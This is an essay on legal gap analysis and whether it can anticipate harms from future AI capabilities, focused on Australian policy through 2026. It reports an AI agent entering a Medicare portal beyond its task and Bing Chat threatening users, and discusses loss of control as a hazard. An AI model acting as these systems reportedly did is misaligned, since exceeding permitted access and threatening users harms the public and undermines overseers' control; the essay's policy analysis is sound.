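# Can legal gap analyses anticipate risks from AI capabilities that do not yet exist?

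## What a legal gap analysis is and how one is carried out

A legal gap analysis is a systematic check of existing laws against a technology, to find risks that those laws cover badly or not at all. Governments usually commission the analysis, and lawyers do most of it with help from scientists or engineers. Past analyses dealt with nanomaterials, whose particles measure billionths of a metre, and with synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts. Artificial intelligence is the latest subject, and some policymakers want reviewers to finish a gap analysis before any parliament passes an AI-specific law.

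How sensible that is depends partly on whether reviewers can use this method to find hazards from capabilities that do not yet exist. AI systems gain abilities quickly, so a law that takes years to pass will have to deal with systems that nobody has built yet.

A gap here means a situation for which the law has no rule, an unclear rule, or a rule that gives an unsuitable result. Some scholars use the word more narrowly. In *Structuring Techlaw*, the American law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) classify "legal gaps" as a kind of doubt about whether any rule applies, and treat rules that apply but work badly as a separate problem. Most government reviews cover both problems, so the wider meaning is more useful.

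### The steps, with an invented example

Legal gap analysis has no single standard procedure. Tilburg University, describing Mara Păun's research, notes that until recently nobody had a systematic way to identify and address mismatches between law and technology. Păun proposes a framework of questions in three phases. The reviewers at Cardiff University who studied nanomaterials used their own criteria, and Australia's Productivity Commission has proposed a procedure for AI. Siemaszko, Kalisz and colleagues (2021) give fuller instructions in *Report on adapting methods for legal analysis of emerging technologies*. They wrote it for SIENNA, an EU-funded project, after colleagues had tried an earlier version on genomics, AI and robotics, and human enhancement. The earlier version suited all three fields but gave little advice on which issues to pick or how to judge whether a law was adequate.

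Suppose a company wants to sell a knee-high robot that rolls along pavements to deliver groceries to people's doors. The government asks two lawyers and an engineer to check the law before the robot goes on sale.

They start by listing what the robot is for and what it can do. A use case is a particular application in a particular setting, such as carrying prescription medicines to housebound patients. A capability is anything the machine can do, whether or not anyone uses it yet. For example, the robot needs a camera to steer, so it can also film through windows. Siemaszko and colleagues recommend doing this at three levels: the technology in general (self-steering machines), the product (this robot, with its battery and camera) and the application (the medicine round). A team that works only at the general level will miss medicines law, and one that looks only at medicine rounds may overlook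 problems common to all self-steering machines.

The team then draws up a list of hazards from these uses. A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a battery that might catch fire or a low box in the path of a blind pedestrian. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard leads to harm with how severe that harm would be. The battery is a hazard from the day the engineer specifies it, but nobody can say much about the risk without knowing how often such batteries burn and where people will keep the robots. Siemaszko and colleagues suggest that the team find issues through published literature and interviews with experts, including campaigners and others who have dealt with a problem in practice.

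The team then lists the laws that bear on the hazards it has identified. It does not try to collect every law that might apply to a robot, which Siemaszko and colleagues think is probably impossible and of doubtful value anyway. None of the listed laws will mention pavement robots, but that alone does not mean there is a gap. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who had to decide a case about a butter churn and could find no law about churns. General rules on product safety, liability and personal data apply to things that their drafters had never heard of.

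Then the team tests each law against the same questions. The three kinds of uncertainty that Crootof and Ard describe convert easily into a checklist:

- Does an existing rule apply, and does it conflict with another rule that also applies?
- If it applies, does it achieve what its makers wanted?
- Which court or agency has the authority and the competence to apply it and keep it up to date?

Siemaszko and colleagues describe the middle question as whether the law is still "fit for purpose", and they include enforcement in it. A rule that seems adequate as written can fail because breaches have become too expensive to detect.

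Much of the testing consists of checking triggers, the conditions that make a legal duty apply, such as a weight threshold, a listed substance or a person's intent. In the example, the traffic act applies to vehicles that weigh more than 50 kilograms and have a driver. The robot weighs 30 kilograms and has no driver, so the act imposes no duties on anybody. A town by-law fines any person who "leaves" an object on the pavement, but when a robot stalls outside a shop, it is unclear whether anyone has left it there. An equipment regulation with a broader trigger requires a rear-view mirror on everything with a motor, including the robot. Delivery firms must log their drivers' hours to keep tired people off the road, but the robot has no driver. Product safety law covers the battery adequately, so the team records no gap there.

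In *A Preliminary Investigation of a Methodology for Technically Informed Drafting and Revision*, Cristiano and Angelini treat badly placed triggers, which they call misaligned applicability thresholds, as a separate category from gaps and over-regulation. They propose to find all three by comparing what a law requires with what engineers can build, measure and verify. In a trial on the EU's AI Act, they used software, including a language model, for the first comparison, and two human experts reconciled the results.

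Once the team has sorted its findings, it recommends changes. It might propose a lower weight limit in the traffic act, a named operator for each robot, official guidance on the by-law, and an exemption from the mirror rule. Siemaszko and colleagues leave this step to others. In *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, Leenes (2026) also has analysts study existing law before anyone asks whether the state should intervene. Leenes is careful here because some gaps are only apparent. People who think of a business as "e-commerce" may not notice that old law on distance selling already covers it. Companies also sometimes misdescribe the facts on purpose to get rules that favour them.

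### Sorting the gaps

Many writers sort legal gaps using the categories of the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she compared the legal trouble that followed railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and genetic testing, and found the same four problems each time.

- A new activity may need a rule of its own. Railways brought physical dangers to their workers and to the towns along the line.
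- It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies. After IVF, one woman could provide the egg and another give birth, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" no longer picked out one person.
- A rule may cover too little or too much. US disability law, as the courts read it in 2007, protected workers with a current impairment but perhaps not those whom an employer rejected over a genetic test. In the other direction, carriers normally had to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which made little sense for a railway.
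- A rule may be obsolete. California's 1872 code presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child, a presumption that lost much of its point once laboratories could test paternity.

The robot raised one problem of each kind. The traffic act imposed no duties, the meaning of a by-law was unclear, a mirror requirement served no purpose, and a required log of drivers had no drivers to record.

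For Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez searched the academic literature for existing or future AI-related gaps in US regulation and found fifty. Six called for new or adapted regulation, ten were obsolete rules, thirteen were rules that covered too much or too little, and twenty-one were uncertainties, such as which weapons count as autonomous. Gutierrez concluded that existing US policy was fairly well placed to cope, though future applications might change that. The count shows what kinds of gaps reviewers tend to find. It is weaker support for his conclusion, because a confusing definition counts as much as a missing safety rule, and a literature search can only find problems that somebody has already written about.

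The categories also do not settle how to fix a problem. Rules that name no technology can still fail to fit later inventions, although many lawyers favour them for that purpose. Bennett Moses gives the example of car brakes. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road is fairer to other existing kinds of brake than a law requiring anti-lock brakes, but it would still ban a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Only wording as general as "all must act so as to preserve human life" would avoid every such problem, and it gives a carmaker no guidance on how to build a car.

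### The pacing problem and the horizon

Recommendations take time to become law, and technology changes faster than law does, which scholars call the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies write rules slowly and lawsuits take years, so outdated rules govern some activities and others have no real oversight. For example, Congress passed the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time involved digital tapes. As Bennett Moses points out, the Act did nothing for them when people began copying music over the internet.

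Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* describes an "information problem": regulators who act at the first sign of a new technology may waste their effort on one that never catches on, or write rules that are too loose or too strict. The legal scholar Joshua Fairfield is more hopeful. He writes that law can keep up and that lawyers often wait years for a technology to mature, but adds that the disconnect between law and technology will grow unless people start adapting the law now. These accounts are compatible. Waiting for information is reasonable when harms arrive slowly and people can undo them, and much less so otherwise.

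A gap analysis might shorten the delay by starting before the technology is in use. The team then has to decide how far into the future to look. Teams with limited time tend to look only a short way ahead, and the written guidance supports that choice. If there are too many issues to study, Siemaszko and colleagues suggest prioritizing those that already affect human rights, or soon might, over "more speculative, distant" threats. That advice is defensible for a team with one year and a small budget, but it means that a capability nobody has built may be dropped before the team examines any law.

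"The future" covers three rather different things, however, and a review might manage one of them and fail at another.

A new use of an existing capability is the easiest to anticipate. For example, someone will eventually use the grocery robot to deliver illegal drugs. It can already carry small packages to a stranger's door, so the reviewers only have to imagine how people might use it, without forecasting new capabilities.

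A capability that experts expect but nobody has yet demonstrated is harder to analyze. If engineers say that robots will be climbing stairs and opening doors within five years, the team can examine today how trespass law would apply to such a robot. The quality of that analysis depends on whether the team consults engineers and whether their forecast is roughly right.

Last, there are capabilities that nobody has described, so no current example is possible. The California paternity rule illustrates a past one. Its drafters provided for the obvious ways people in 1872 could know that a husband was not the father. Scientists discovered blood groups about three decades later, courts were hearing blood-test evidence by the 1930s, and the legislature changed the rule in 1980. Even a more diligent drafter probably could not have provided for blood tests.

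Bennett Moses uses two philosophers' ideas of vagueness to explain the difficulty. For H.L.A. Hart, a word like "vehicle" has a clear core and a doubtful edge that includes roller skates and toy cars, and a careful lawmaker can shrink the edge by saying which of them count. Friedrich Waismann thought that some doubt would survive any definition, because a case that nobody considered can always arise, such as a finch that suddenly explodes. Gap analysts can deal well with Hart's problem by going through the known borderline cases and settling them one by one. For cases that nobody considered, the most they can do is ensure that some court or agency has the power to respond.

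### Four questions for judging a review

Reviews from the early 2000s onwards are now old enough to check against what happened. Four questions do most of the work.

1. Were the gaps it named real? A gap was real if a court or regulator facing the problem would have had no rule, an unclear one or an unsuitable one. Later cases and enforcement records are better evidence of this than the reviewers' own confidence.

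2. Were they closed, and when? A new statute can close a gap, and so can a court ruling or an agency's reinterpretation of an old rule. The date matters because a gap that lawmakers close after people have been hurt did not benefit much from early warning.

3. Did the feared harm occur? If it did, the reviewers had found a real hazard. If it did not, there are several possible explanations: the risk may have been low all along, a new rule may have prevented the harm, the product may have flopped, or too little time may have passed.

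4. What arrived that it had not named? This is the most direct test of anticipation and the easiest to apply unfairly, since anyone can list a review's omissions twenty years later. The fair comparison is with what people had already published when the reviewers finished. Missing the drug-carrying robot would be a failure of the review. Missing a machine that no engineer had yet imagined would say more about the limits of the method.

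## The case for reviewing existing law first

*Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) gives the fullest defence of reviewing existing law first. It is the final report of a year-long inquiry by Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government on economic policy. The Commission recommended that agencies check their laws for gaps that AI opens, and that the government wait for the results before considering any economy-wide AI law. Even then, it would allow laws that name AI only for particular use cases where lawmakers cannot adapt an existing framework well enough and technology-neutral rules would not work. Technology-neutral rules address conduct or harm without naming the technology involved.

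The recommendation was aimed at the government's September 2024 proposal to turn ten voluntary "guardrails" into legal requirements for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails included testing models, planning for risks and being open about data. By the time the Commission reported, ministers had moved away from the idea. Their National AI Plan, released shortly before the report, relies on existing, largely technology-neutral law.

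### Old harms by new means

The argument starts from the claim that AI mostly makes existing dangers worse. The Productivity Commission reached this conclusion after going through the harms that people had raised with it, including mistakes in health care, biased decisions, emissions from AI's energy use and terrorists' use of generated content. Deepfakes and the manipulation of public opinion are both old problems, but AI lets people produce the material far more cheaply and in much larger quantities. Regulators should therefore concentrate on the added risk. Few of the gaps that Gutierrez counted in US regulation called for new or adapted rules, which gives this some support.

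If the claim is right, lawmakers can prepare for a future capability without predicting it. A ban on discriminating against job applicants covers a prejudiced manager, a biased hiring program and whatever employers use in 2040, because it prohibits the harm regardless of the means. A law against the reckless use of AI in hiring would lose its value once employers moved on to another technology. The Commission also argues that employers could evade such a law by discriminating with a different tool, and that the law would give firms a reason to avoid AI even where older methods did as much damage.

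In *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, Dudley-Nicholson quotes Geoff Webb of Monash University, who makes much the same case. Webb argues that if an AI system should not do something, no system should, and that a law about AI encourages lawyers to argue that a product is not AI.

This is the best reason to think a gap analysis could protect people from systems nobody has built. It works for old harms caused by new means, which may well be the majority. It works less well where, as with Bennett Moses's car brakes, a fully neutral rule would be too vague to follow. The Commission accepts that neutral rules are sometimes inadequate and also uses cars as its example, citing Australia's requirement that imported models meet detailed design rules.

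The argument also depends on the word "few". It does not cover capabilities that cause harms with no older counterpart, or harms that the law punishes only when a person intended them. The Commission itself expects AI to produce new goods and services that are hard to predict and likely to have wide-ranging effects. It was writing about productivity, but there is no obvious reason to expect the harms to be easier to predict than the benefits.

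### The price of legislating early

The other argument for reviewing existing law first is economic. The Productivity Commission thinks AI could plausibly add about A$116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade, though it stresses that the estimate is uncertain. It worries that badly designed rules would put some of that gain at risk.

The Commission first objected that the guardrails would duplicate existing rules. Makers of medical devices, for example, already have to meet similar requirements, so a second set would raise their costs without making patients safer. It also objected that the guardrails regulated companies' processes, which does not directly prevent harm. And the proposal classed every general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and be built into many products) as high-risk if it passed a technical threshold not yet specified. That could have covered ordinary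 chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Another argument for reviewing existing law first concerns investment. The Australian Information Industry Association told the Commission that unfinished legislation was making firms wait and see. MYOB, which sells accounting software, wanted to know what counted as high-risk and who in the supply chain would be liable. The Commission also cited studies of the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One found that the GDPR halved the entry of new apps into the global market, and another that investment in European technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States.

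The business testimony is weaker support for reviewing existing law first than it appears. Businesses complained about uncertainty, and a government that spends years on gap analyses while keeping AI-specific law in reserve also leaves them uncertain. Montu, a health care company, told the Commission that having no clear rules also creates risks.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney made a similar point in response to the Commission's interim report of August 2025. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (Davis, Sacher and Santow, 2025) argued that firms need predictable rules because AI investments take a long time to pay back. It also fairly criticised the Commission for putting a figure on AI's benefits but not on its harms. But it goes too far in claiming that there is "little, if any" evidence that laws like the GDPR stifle innovation, given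 the studies that the Commission cites. Those studies mostly cover the short term, as the Commission admits, and measure what a privacy law cost but not what it prevented, so they are an uncertain guide to the effects of rules for high-risk AI.

### The procedure

The Productivity Commission asks each review to consider:

1. how people use AI now or are likely to use it in the near future, and whether those uses increase the risk of serious harm compared with what is happening, or would probably happen, without AI;
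2. which of the parties involved can influence the risks and the outcomes;
3. whether an existing regulation deals with the risk adequately, or whether it needs extending, modifying or better enforcement.

The distinctive part of the review is the first step's comparison of the harm expected with and without AI. Suppose that telephone fraudsters would cheat 1,000 pensioners a year without AI, and that voice-imitation software raises the number to 1,500. The review covers only the extra 500. This stops reviewers from blaming AI for every fraud that involves a computer. It also requires them to estimate how much harm the technology adds, which is much easier once criminals have started using it.

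The Commission suggests that reviewers look for gaps by asking what new forms of harm might appear, how AI could frustrate enforcement, and how automation might displace laws written for workers or operators. The delivery robot, which has no driver to log, is a small example of the last problem. If reviewers find a gap, the Commission wants them to check first whether the government can clarify or amend an existing law, or strengthen the regulator. They should consider a new law only after that, and it should have net benefits, be technology-neutral and add as little as possible to what major economies require.

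The agency that already knows the use case should conduct each review, in consultation with consumers, industry and experts. A medicines regulator knows ways a diagnostic device can fail that a general AI office might miss. To keep the reviews consistent, the Commission wants the agencies to collaborate with the Australian AI Safety Institute, a new government body that monitors and tests emerging AI.

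The Commission looks only a short way ahead, and it leaves "near future" undefined. Its best answer to the charge of short-sightedness is to treat gap analysis as part of a regulator's regular upkeep of its laws, so the next review could cover a capability that was too distant for the last one. That could work if reviews happen more often than the technology changes and the institute passes on what it learns, but the formal recommendation does not set an interval between reviews.

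### The medicines review as a template

Australia had already begun reviewing its existing laws. The 2024–25 federal budget provided just under A$40 million over five years for policy on safe and responsible AI, including work to clarify and strengthen existing laws. The Productivity Commission reported that the health department, the Treasury and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had completed reviews. The central bank and the financial regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews.

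The Commission calls the TGA's review particularly rigorous and offers it as a template. The TGA examined one statute, the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, and consulted the public. It concluded that the law was "largely appropriate" for the growing use of AI in medical products. It also found words whose application to AI was unclear, including "manufacturer" and "sponsor", which both trigger duties under the Act. Many of the findings needed more review and consultation before anyone could specify a change.

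Keeping to one statute made the findings easy to trace to particular provisions. It also made the exercise narrower than a search for hazards, and the TGA left broader questions of AI policy aside. The Commission suggests that future reviews state, among other things, which AI risk each proposed change is meant to address. This would help a good deal, because a team can review an Act's definitions well without considering how a more capable system might harm a patient.

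### Four types of gap

The Productivity Commission sorts legal gaps by how AI affects a harm, whereas Bennett Moses sorts them by what is wrong with a rule.

| How AI opens the gap | Examples | First response |
|---|---|---|
| It creates a new harm or makes a rare one much more common | Sexual deepfakes made without consent | A new technology-neutral rule |
| The law covers the harm, but perhaps not when AI is involved | Unclear definitions in consumer and medicines law | Amend the law to make clear that it applies |
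| The law applies, but AI makes the harm much more likely | Fraud, breaches of privacy, environmental damage | Stronger enforcement or higher penalties |
| The law applies, but liability is harder to establish | A "black box" system whose role in causing harm is hard to prove | Depends on the circumstances |

The second row draws partly on the Treasury's review of the Australian Consumer Law. An app may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's brand, and the Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" might need amending to make clear what each business has to do. This work is useful, and lawyers can do it without forecasting future AI capabilities.

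The Commission uses sexual deepfakes as its example of a gap that parliament closed well. These images were once difficult and expensive to make, but AI made them very cheap, and they spread online. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it an offence to distribute sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The offence does not depend on how the image was made, so it should still apply to images made with newer software.

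The Act's drafting supports the argument for neutral law, and a rule written this way can last well into the future. But the Act is poor evidence of foresight. Parliament acted after the images had spread, which was too late for the first victims, and by the Commission's own account deepfakes had existed for a long time.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is a harder test. The Commission lists it as a potential harm of AI, under malfunctions, alongside unreliability and bias. The list comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. The Commission does not mention loss of control when it discusses the four types of gap.

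The first type, new harms, is broad enough to include loss of control. The fourth comes close, because the Commission asks whether the law might treat an AI model as a person's "agent", but that question is about who is responsible for the damage afterwards. The more serious obstacle is that reviewers begin with the uses of AI, and nobody uses a system in order to lose control of it. It is also unclear which agency should consider the hazard. The medicines regulator can fairly say that loss of control is not a question about medicines, and the consumer regulator can say something similar. Unless the AI Safety Institute assigns the hazard to an agency, every agency could review its own area thoroughly and still leave it out.

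### The dispute over order

The Australian debate was mainly about what should happen while the gap analyses were being done. Hardly anyone opposed the analyses themselves. The interim report had recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the analyses were complete, and business groups generally agreed. Unions, children's charities and several AI policy groups wanted dedicated legislation sooner. When Treasurer Jim Chalmers promised a gap analysis in August 2025, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Dudley-Nicholson that the government was dithering, and that this was discouraging investors and leaving people unprotected.

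Davis and colleagues propose doing both at once. They consider checking all Australian law "Herculean" and unnecessary. They argue that the government should instead quickly analyze the areas where AI poses the greatest risks, many of which are already known, and reform the laws in those areas first. Their list includes consumer, discrimination, online safety, copyright and employment law, along with privacy reforms the government had already accepted.

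They also want framework legislation, a general law that supplies default definitions and rules which other statutes can depart from. It would define risk and require developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable steps to reduce it. It would also presume that people responsible for a decision are liable for its effects when they use AI to make it, unless they can show otherwise. This presumption is aimed at the Commission's fourth type of gap, and it would apply in every sector, even before each regulator had found the problem.

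The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, took a middle position in its submission, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It supported the analyses and agreed that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, preferring expanded existing laws and targeted new ones to a comprehensive AI Act. But it opposed the pause, because the technology was moving quickly and businesses throughout the economy were adopting it. It also asked for mandatory guardrails as a priority, which is in some tension with calling AI-specific rules a last resort, though the Law Council could reply that a last resort may still be urgent.

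The Productivity Commission replies in its final report that the analyses themselves protect people, because they lead agencies to apply and repair existing laws, and it wants them done urgently. It accepts that AI-specific legislation may prove necessary. But it argues against drafting guardrails in parallel with the analyses, because the drafters would not have had the results and so could not have made clear how the new duties fitted with the old ones.

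That is a good argument against passing a detailed code early, but a weaker one against framework legislation, which consists largely of defaults that later statutes can override. The reply also does not address the chance that the analyses run late. The Commission asks agencies to finish "as soon as possible" and to start any missing reviews immediately, but its recommendation contains no deadline and no interim protection if the reviews take years. How much this matters depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities arrive, which the Commission does not estimate. Davis and colleagues predicted that delay would lead parliament to legislate in haste after each emergency.

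### What Australia did in 2026

At first the Australian Government kept to the Commission's approach. In April 2026, its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks.

By July the Australian government was adding to existing law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy and promised mandatory rules on large data centres' use of power and water, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's briefing *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government's AI safety priorities that month mostly concerned familiar harms. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) names consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety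 and automated decisions.

The incident that would change the debate had already happened by then, but OpenAI did not tell the government about it until September. On 18 June, one of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, got into a Medicare statistics portal while doing an internet research task for the company. It reached non-public files but obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

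The government responded with a gap analysis. The *Terms of Reference*, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 24 September, required officials to judge whether existing laws, offences, liabilities and penalties were adequate to deter cyber incidents involving AI, and to consider what AI companies should report and to whom. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour", which roughly means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions.

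Ministers also announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model's harmful conduct. No change to the criminal law is in force yet, and EconoTimes reports that the government will consult further before anyone drafts a bill.

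Less than a year after the Commission reported, Australia was planning law specifically about AI, and an emergency was a major reason, as Davis and colleagues had warned. It was not the only reason, since the July announcements came before ministers knew of the breach. The planned duties fall on companies that build the most advanced models, a much smaller group than the guardrails would have covered. The episode also does not prove that guardrails would have stopped the agent.

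The Commission's four types could have covered the incident as a gap of the second or fourth type. A person who deliberately broke into a government portal could be prosecuted, but it is doubtful who would be when an agent does so unprompted. An agency that had asked this question in early 2026 might have found the gap before the breach exposed it. The review also took less than seven weeks, so a quick analysis of one serious risk appears feasible.

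Outsiders cannot judge how good that analysis was because ministers released the recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested they did so for national security reasons, according to Information Age. The Commission had asked the government to complete its reviews and publish them. Without the full report, outsiders also cannot check whether officials found that existing law could not be adapted, which is the Commission's condition for AI-specific rules.

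Slower reforms are going ahead separately. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) adds that the government has released draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care, and intends to legislate national AI standards in early 2027. A consultation paper from September 2026 proposes that the standards include safety conditions for training the most advanced models.

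## The case that the method finds only the hazards put into it

Australian officials reviewed the law on cyber incidents involving AI only after an AI agent had got into a Medicare portal. Perhaps nobody had got round to it earlier. But the sequence also fits a more general criticism of gap analysis, which is that reviewers find gaps around the hazards somebody has already handed them and miss the rest. The criticism rests on three premises:

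1. A gap analysis matches a list of hazards or uses to the laws that bear on them.
2. The list comes from what people already know about or already do.
3. Reading the laws adds nothing to the list.

If all three are true, a hazard that is missing from the list at the start will still be missing at the end.

The first premise is a fair description of the published procedures. In Siemaszko and colleagues' procedure, a team collects issues before choosing which laws to examine, and the Productivity Commission starts with the ways people use AI.

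The second premise is ambiguous, because people know about far more than they use. If reviewers may list anything an expert has described, the argument shows only that they will miss hazards nobody has thought of, which is true of every method and hardly counts against this one. The criticism has force only if something skews reviewers' lists towards harms that are already happening, a tendency called present-harm bias.

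The third premise is the most open to challenge, although it looks obvious because statutes contain no facts about future machines. Some simple logic shows where it can be challenged.

### Missing answers and unsuitable answers

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave a formal account of legal gaps in *Normative Systems* (1971). The analyst starts with the properties that matter to a legal problem. A situation either has or lacks each property, so n independent properties give 2^n possible cases. The analyst then looks up what the law requires in each case. A case for which the law has no answer is a "normative gap". Ratti and Rodríguez, in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, call a legal system complete when every set of relevant facts has a legal consequence.

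Rodríguez (1999), in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa*, retells an example from the Argentine Civil Code. Someone occupying another person's land transfers it to a third person, and the true owner wants it back. Under the code, the outcome depended on whether the occupier acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. These three yes-or-no questions give eight possible cases. The code had rules for some combinations but none for the case where both acted in good faith and the recipient paid. Someone who knew nothing about land disputes could have found that gap by listing the eight cases and checking each against the rules.

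The clerk would miss other gaps, those that depend on a property the law doesn't mention. Suppose a chemicals law asks whether a substance is toxic in bulk, meaning in ordinary lumps and powders, and whether a company makes more than one tonne of it a year. Those two properties give four cases, and the law covers all four. Then a toxicologist points out that particles smaller than 100 nanometres can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Particle size is a third property, so there are now eight cases.

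| Toxic in bulk? | Over one tonne a year? | Duty if particles are 100 nanometres or larger | Duty if particles are smaller than 100 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Licence and full safety tests | Licence and full safety tests |
| Yes | No | Warning label | Warning label |
| No | Yes | Registration | Registration |
| No | No | None | None |

The law still has an answer for all eight cases, because nothing in it depends on particle size. Suppose a company makes 200 kilograms a year of a powder that is harmless in lumps but inflames the lungs as very fine particles. The company falls in the bottom right-hand box, which lists its duties as "None". The clerk would count that as an answer and report that the law is complete.

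Alchourrón and Bulygin call this second kind an "axiological gap". The law has an answer, but an unsuitable one, because lawmakers overlooked a property that should have made a difference. The test compares two cases that differ only in one property. The property is relevant in fact if the law treats the cases differently, and it ought to be relevant if the law should treat them differently. In the example, particle size ought to be relevant but is not. Rodríguez adds that a bad answer alone does not make an axiological gap. If lawmakers had considered particle size and written a separate rule for it, but set the duty too low, they would have made a poor law without overlooking anything.

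A German case from 1927 shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of gap. A doctor performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The criminal code punished abortion without exceptions, but the court held that the code had a gap, stretched the article on necessity to fill it, and acquitted the doctor. As Alchourrón and Bulygin read it, the code clearly required punishment, because the necessity article covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. The court thought this unjust because the code took no account of the danger to the woman's life.

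The confusion matters for gap analysis because reviewers find missing answers and unsuitable answers in different ways. They can find a missing answer by working through the combinations of properties that the law already uses. To find an unsuitable answer, somebody has to add a property that the law does not use, and in the chemicals example a toxicologist supplied it. The Cardiff reviewers did find thresholds with this weakness in the law on nanomaterials, but they knew from the outset that particle size was the issue.

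A gap in the law may be hard to recognize, because many legal systems treat whatever they do not forbid as permitted, and a court can therefore decide a case that no lawmaker considered. Ratti and Rodríguez distinguish positive permission, where a rule allows the act, from negative permission, where no rule forbids it. Someone who builds a machine with a wholly new ability usually has only negative permission. A criminal court would probably acquit either way, but only positive permission is a sign that anybody decided the matter. Lawmakers sometimes fail to foresee a situation and sometimes choose to leave it alone, as Verenich (2017) notes in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*. The wording of the law rarely shows which happened, and a reviewer who wants to call the law's silence a gap has to say what harm it allows.

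### Where present-harm bias comes from

So reviewers need someone to supply the missing columns. The columns they get might concern present harms for at least five reasons. If a government could remove one of these reasons by commissioning the same kind of review with different instructions, the fault lies in the commissioning and the method is sound.

Every gap analysis needs a list of things to test the law against, but the method doesn't require that they be uses. Whoever writes the instructions makes that choice, and could instead list capabilities, such as a grocery robot's ability to film through windows.

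Listing capabilities does not fully solve the problem, because the team still has to learn about them from somewhere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes several biases in the published evidence on AI. One is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on why it happened. Another is that researchers tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to detect a language model's openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but much harder to detect the subtler associations that remain after developers have trained the remarks away. Reviewers who rely on the literature and on interviews, as Siemaszko and colleagues suggest, will inherit these biases. A government could give reviewers the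 power to demand companies' internal records, which would help with the first bias more than the second.

How far ahead a legal gap analysis looks depends almost entirely on the question it is commissioned to answer. The Productivity Commission asked about the "near future", and a minister could as easily ask about the next fifteen years. But the method does impose a limit, because a lawyer applying a law needs to know things like what the machine weighs, who owns it and who can switch it off. A review of "robots in 2050" would have few such facts, and most of its findings would be "it depends". A longer horizon helps only where somebody can describe the future capability in reasonable detail.

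A gap analysis that examines one use case at a time can miss hazards that arise when many systems fail together. Suppose 5,000 delivery robots run the same software and a faulty update stops all of them at once, some across the entrances of fire stations. A reviewer who examines medicine deliveries, then supermarket deliveries, then parcel deliveries will judge the risk of a stalled robot to be small each time, because no single use case covers the whole fleet. Much the same could happen with a general-purpose AI model that thousands of products share.

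The government can change the instructions here too, since Siemaszko and colleagues already tell teams to look at the technology in general as well as at its applications. But lawyers are trained to ask who did what to whom, and Alchourrón and Bulygin themselves observed that a jurist always works on a limited field of problems. Use cases suit that training, so a team made up only of lawyers will probably return to them.

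The Productivity Commission wants reviewers to count only the harm that AI adds. In principle, this can include new hazards. If a harm could not happen without AI, the baseline is zero and all of the harm counts. But reviewers must also estimate the harm with AI. This is hard for a disaster that has never happened, because there are no past cases to count as there are for fraud, and reviewers may be tempted to set that figure at zero too.

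A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But a shuttle that failed on one launch in ten would have a 39% chance of nine clean launches in a row (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). The method does not require reviewers to treat a short clean record as proof of safety. This bias comes from the instructions and from reviewers who follow them carelessly.

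**Each regulator's limited remit.** Loss of control is one hazard that could fall between agencies. Crootof and Ard complain that studies of single technologies, though individually useful, lead to "siloed and potentially incomplete analyses". They cite Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas and four colleagues, who in 2020 called the usual domain-by-domain study of AI law fragmented. Reviews are often limited for good reasons, as a 2014 review of synthetic biology law presumably was. But these limits depend on who is assigned the work, and a government can change that by appointing one team to cover hazards that fall between agencies.

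Most of the bias therefore comes from the instructions, which are easy to rewrite. So the critics' argument applies more to the reviews governments order than to gap analysis itself. A minister under pressure to act on deepfakes has little reason to ask reviewers to look further ahead and list harms that have not yet occurred.

### Finding problems and proving them

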